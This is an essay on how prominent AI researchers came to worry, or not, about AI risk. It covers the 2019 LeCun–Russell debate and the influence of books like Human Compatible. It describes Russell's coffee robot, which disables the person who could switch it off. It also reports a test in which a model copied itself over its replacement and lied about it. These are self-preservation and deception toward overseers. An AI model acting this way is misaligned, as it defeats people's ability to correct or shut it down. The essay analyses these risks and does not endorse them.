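In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (LeCun, 2019), published in *Scientific American* on 26 September 2019, LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued that AI never had to evolve and so never developed the survival instinct that leads animals to dominate others. When LeCun shared the article on Facebook, Russell, Bengio and others debated it with him, and a reader saved the thread as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

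Russell replied by turning his coffee robot into a small decision problem, in which the robot can press a button that disables the person who might switch it off. The robot's only reward is the coffee, worth 1, and the chance that the person switches it off is *p*. Its expected reward is 1 − *p* if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it presses the button. It therefore presses the button whenever *p* is above zero, even though nobody gave it a survival instinct.

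Zador objected that real people would fight back. If attacking someone carries a probability *q* that the robot never delivers the coffee, pressing the button is worth 1 − *q*, and the robot does it only if *q* is smaller than *p*. Zador thought this would hardly ever happen. He added that an all-powerful robot could protect itself in other ways, such as putting a force field around its off switch. Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to prevent. With the force field example, Zador had conceded more than he seemed to intend, because instrumental convergence predicts that machines will resist shutdown, whether or not they use violence.

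LeCun argued mainly that designers would build in safeguards. If they deduct *c* points for attacking a person, pressing the button is worth 1 − *c*, and the robot leaves the person alone as long as *c* is larger than *p*. He thought designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to leave out such penalties, or to have no way of adding more when something unforeseen went wrong. He added that the robot has no reason to preserve itself once it has delivered the coffee, and claimed that a machine with similar computing power, built only to stop a rogue AI, would always beat it.

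Russell said that people put wrong objectives into powerful systems all the time, such as social media software that maximises clicks. LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, replied that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell took that as proof of his point, since the company must have found that the objective was wrong, while LeCun saw it as the ordinary process of correction.

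LeCun and Russell agreed more than their tone suggests. LeCun accepted that designing good objectives is hard, that nobody can predict all the consequences of fixed incentives, and that people must therefore be able to change a machine's objectives. He thought they disagreed about how likely people are to accidentally build a machine powerful enough to threaten humanity whose objectives they can't change. Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher at IBM, agreed with Russell that getting machines to share human values was an unsolved problem, but was more hopeful of solving it.

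Bengio summarised the arguments for both sides and took a position between them. LeCun had suggested using one powerful AI to set another's objectives, much as one neural network can judge another's images. Bengio replied that such judges tend to be biased, and that a network trained against a fixed judge eventually produces the same kind of output every time. He also worried that as AI systems and companies become more powerful, their mistakes will do more damage and leave less time for correction. This last point is a good reply to LeCun's example of Facebook, which had years to notice its mistake.

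Nobody in the debate announced a change of mind or cited any of the five books, although Russell, one of the main participants, published *Human Compatible* at about the same time. The debate shows that some of the field's leaders knew the argument well by 2019, but they could have learned it from Russell directly rather than from a book.

### Bengio and *Human Compatible*

Bengio described his change of mind in August 2023 in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He writes that he "read and evaluated" a preprint of *Human Compatible* and understood Russell's argument intellectually, but was "somehow looking the other way" and had not taken in what it meant for his own career. He still believed that AI research was good for science and society on balance, and was content to carry on with his work while others studied safety.

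He explains why the argument had so little effect. He thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away and would probably work quite differently from current systems, making it hard to design safety mechanisms for it. Many respondents to the AI Impacts surveys may have reasoned similarly when they called Russell's problem important but no more valuable to work on than other problems.

When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Bengio looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two he was more impressed than he had expected to be. GPT-4 followed in March 2023 and was visibly better at deliberate reasoning, probably without any fundamental change in design. Bengio had been working for over two years on a method to improve such reasoning. He cut his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. That spring he signed an open letter calling for caution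 with systems more powerful than GPT-4. After reading more about safety, he concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable. Time reports that it took him all winter and much of the spring to adjust.

Bengio gave more weight to his family in a 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*. He said he knew some of the arguments from "a number of books" and from talking to people, but did not take them seriously until he thought about his children and grandchild, who he feared might not have a life in 10 or 20 years. The two accounts are consistent, because ChatGPT had led him to expect the danger while his grandchild, then a toddler, was still young.

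Bengio's later arguments are very close to Russell's. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (July 2024), he considers an AI with a main goal *G* and a safety rule *S* written in ordinary language. There is no problem if the AI can easily achieve *G* while respecting every reasonable reading of *S*. Otherwise, it has to search for a way to satisfy both, and it will tend to find a reading that follows the letter of *S* but defeats its purpose. Corporate lawyers do the same with tax law, and legislators then close the loophole, but Bengio doubts that people would get many chances to close loopholes with a superintelligent AI. This is a version of the value-misalignment argument, and also an answer to LeCun, whose safeguards are rules like *S*.

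In the 2025 talk, Bengio explains self-preservation much as Russell did with the coffee robot. He had known this argument since at least 2019, and he may well have been drawing on *Human Compatible*. If so, he did not change his plans when he read the book, but he used its argument about six years later.

Bengio had other sources, though. Russell had explained the coffee robot to him in the Facebook thread. In the 2023 essay, Bengio thanks, among others, David Krueger, the former student whom some people credit with bringing safety research to his laboratory. He also read a lot about safety that spring. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he wrote in 2023 that he had been interested in the subject for about a decade, which would mean his interest began before any of the books came out. The 2024 essay refers readers to the international report on AI safety that he chairs.

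Bengio's own proposal also differs from Russell's. In Russell's assistance games, the machine acts on a person's behalf and asks when it is unsure. Bengio wants to build what he calls a Scientist AI, which has no goals and only predicts. It could guard other AI systems by estimating the probability that an action they propose would cause harm, and blocking the action if that probability was too high. Its predictions would need to be honest, so Bengio wants to change how it learns from text. If a job applicant writes "I agree with you", the training data would record only that the applicant wrote this, since the applicant may be lying to get the job. Bengio credits Christiano and colleagues, rather than Russell, for the problem of getting honest answers.

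Bengio now pursues this idea as scientific director of LawZero, a non-profit. The Singju Post (2026) wrote in February that he had moved from deep anxiety to a more optimistic approach. The introduction to Rob Wiblin's April 2026 interview with him mentions critics who think the Scientist AI will arrive too late because the leading models are improving so fast and are so expensive to match.

### Hinton

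In 2015 Khatchadourian came across Hinton and Bostrom discussing the subject at a Royal Society conference in London. Hinton did not expect AI before 2070 and feared that governments would use it to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he did the research, he admitted that the prospect of discovery was too sweet. Khatchadourian then asked whether people could control an AI, and Hinton answered that less intelligent things do not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones. A baby can control its mother, he said, but only because of "biological hardwiring".

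He therefore already accepted one of the main claims of *Superintelligence*, that it is hard to control something cleverer than yourself, but thought the problem was at least half a century away. He didn't say where he got the idea, and Khatchadourian doesn't report whether he had read the book.

Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could "blow the whistle" about AI taking control, as he put it in WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*. He told *The New York Times* that he no longer expected AI to take 30 to 50 years or more to surpass people. The University of Toronto's *The Godfather in Conversation* links his alarm to the possibility that the kind of digital intelligence behind ChatGPT has an unexpected advantage over the human brain.

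Bengio's 2023 essay summarises that argument as Hinton gave it in a talk in Cambridge. Computers calculate exactly and exchange data very quickly, so many copies of a model can learn from different material and share the results. People share what they know mostly by speaking, at about 39 bits a second, so passing on one megabyte would take about 57 hours of continuous talking.

In 2018, Hinton already held most of the premises behind his later alarm about AI. He told Ford that one person's connections between neurons would be useless to another person, because no two brains are the same. He also expected very advanced AI to consist of many systems that learn from different data and share the results. He drew no alarming conclusion from this then. He seems to have changed his mind by 2023 because he had seen systems good enough to make the comparison with people worth taking seriously. In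 WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*, he says that big language models are much more similar to people than to computer programs.

Hinton has not softened his view since. In an interview with RNZ (2025), New Zealand's public broadcaster, he said that anyone who wants to know what it is like not to be the most intelligent species should "ask a chicken". Bostrom makes the same point with gorillas. That August, Hinton proposed giving AI systems something like maternal instincts, so that they would care for people even after surpassing them. The proposal develops his 2015 remark about the baby and its mother, so it can't be attributed to anything that came out later, including four of the five books.

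### Hofstadter

Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, worked outside deep learning and changed his mind about AI. In *The Economist* in June 2022, he called the language model GPT-3 clueless because it gave confident answers to nonsense questions, such as when Egypt was moved across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time. A year later, he said on a podcast that some of his core beliefs were collapsing and that AI might soon eclipse humanity. He attributed this to the speed of progress, most recently in chatbots, and did not credit a book.

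Douglas Hofstadter's case fits the five books less well than the other two cases do. According to the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, his former student, he told engineers at Google in 2014 that he was terrified of AI. He was afraid that machines would match human creativity with shallow tricks and so make it seem trivial. A machine could do that while pursuing exactly the goals its designers intended.

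### LeCun, Ng and Brooks

LeCun has kept to his view. In October 2024 he told *The Wall Street Journal* that talk of AI soon becoming clever enough to threaten humanity was "complete B.S.", and in late 2025 he announced that he was leaving Meta to found a start-up. He thinks language models won't reach human-level intelligence because they understand too little of the physical world, and he wants to build systems that learn how it works, partly from video. In August 2025 he welcomed Hinton's idea of maternal instincts as a simpler version of his own proposal to build machines that can only pursue the objectives people give them, within fixed limits. Like Russell, he thinks safety depends on how people design objectives, but he expects people to design them well.

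There is now evidence on some of the questions debated in 2019. LeCun wrote then that essentially no AI system was autonomous, which was fair at the time. In the 2025 talk, Bengio describes a test by Apollo Research in which a model learned from its files that a new version would replace it. It planned to copy itself over the new version, did so, and then lied about it. The test counts against LeCun's view that machines won't try to preserve themselves unless someone designs them to. It is less clear that it confirms Russell's argument, because Bengio thinks models may pick up self-preservation partly from the human writing they learn from. The test also doesn't show whether safeguards would work, since the researchers had set it up and could read the model's reasoning.

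Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain, told Ford in 2018 that worrying about evil killer robots was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He had used the comparison since at least 2015, when Khatchadourian quoted it without naming him. Ng said that if children were dying of pollution on Mars, he would want to save them, but that he found it hard to work productively on the problem before anyone had landed there. He thought the hype about killer robots distracted leaders from the harder question of what to do about jobs. Russell replies in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* that researchers are acting more like people who plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they will breathe. In February 2025 Ng wrote in his newsletter that he preferred the term "responsible AI" to "AI safety", because whether AI is safe depends on how people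 apply it.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks told Ford that human-level AI had an even chance of arriving by 2200, and said of existing machines, "We don't have anything anywhere near as good as an insect". He thinks people underestimate how long technology takes. His rule is that a practical product needs a laboratory demonstration about 30 years earlier. For example, a car drove itself down a motorway near Munich in 1987, but self-driving cars were still not in general use in 2018. He also expected human-level AI to need hundreds of new algorithms, whose invention nobody could schedule. In September 2025 he argued that humanoid robots would not learn to use their hands well by watching videos of people, because the videos contain no information about touch.

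Brooks's rule is hard to test on language models because the result depends on the starting date. The transformer, the design behind these models, dates from 2017, only five years before ChatGPT. But the rule would hold if Brooks counted from the 1980s, when researchers developed the method for training neural networks.

Ng and Brooks told Ford why they doubted that superintelligence would arrive soon. Neither mentioned a book. Someone could share their doubts about timing and still accept the value-misalignment argument.

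### The reasons compared

The table sorts the reasons that the three who became more worried have given.

| | Language models | An argument from a book | Conversations | Personal concerns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio | ChatGPT and GPT-4 | *Human Compatible*, which he understood but did not act on | Mentions them, but says they had little effect at first | His children and grandchild |
| Hinton | Chatbots, and the advantages of digital copies | None given | None given, though he had talked to Bostrom | None given |
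| Hofstadter | Chatbots, after earlier surprises | None given | None given | What would remain special about people |

All three researchers who changed their minds name language models as a reason, but only Bengio also names one of the five books. Hinton became at least as worried as Bengio without crediting any of the books, so a researcher evidently didn't need a book to become worried. LeCun remains unpersuaded, although he has seen the same models, including ChatGPT, and people have repeatedly explained Russell's and Bostrom's arguments to him.

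Expectations about timing explain more of the difference. Bengio and Hinton had both thought human-level AI was decades away, but changed their minds after seeing the new models. LeCun and Brooks did not, because they think those models lack something essential. If this is right, *Human Compatible* may have mattered mainly because Bengio, having read it, already knew why a very capable system could be dangerous when he came to believe one might arrive soon. It is impossible to say whether he would have reached the same conclusion without the book, perhaps a few months later.

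Three people are too few to generalise from, and their changes of mind are well known partly because they were already famous. Reporters had much less reason to interview a lecturer who became worried after reading *Superintelligence* in 2015, or one who read it and lost interest. Most of the researchers who credit that book with their careers in alignment were students at the time and had no public position to reverse.

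Bengio may also misremember, since he was writing some four years after he read the preprint, when he had good reason to look for early signs of his later view. His account does match what he said at the time. In 2018 he did not object to other people studying the risk. In 2019 he found it hard to rule out an AI that could foil attempts to control it, and he liked Russell's idea of a machine that is unsure of its objective. Any comments he sent Russell on the preprint would be better evidence than the essay or the talk, because he would have written them before ChatGPT gave him a reason to reread the argument.
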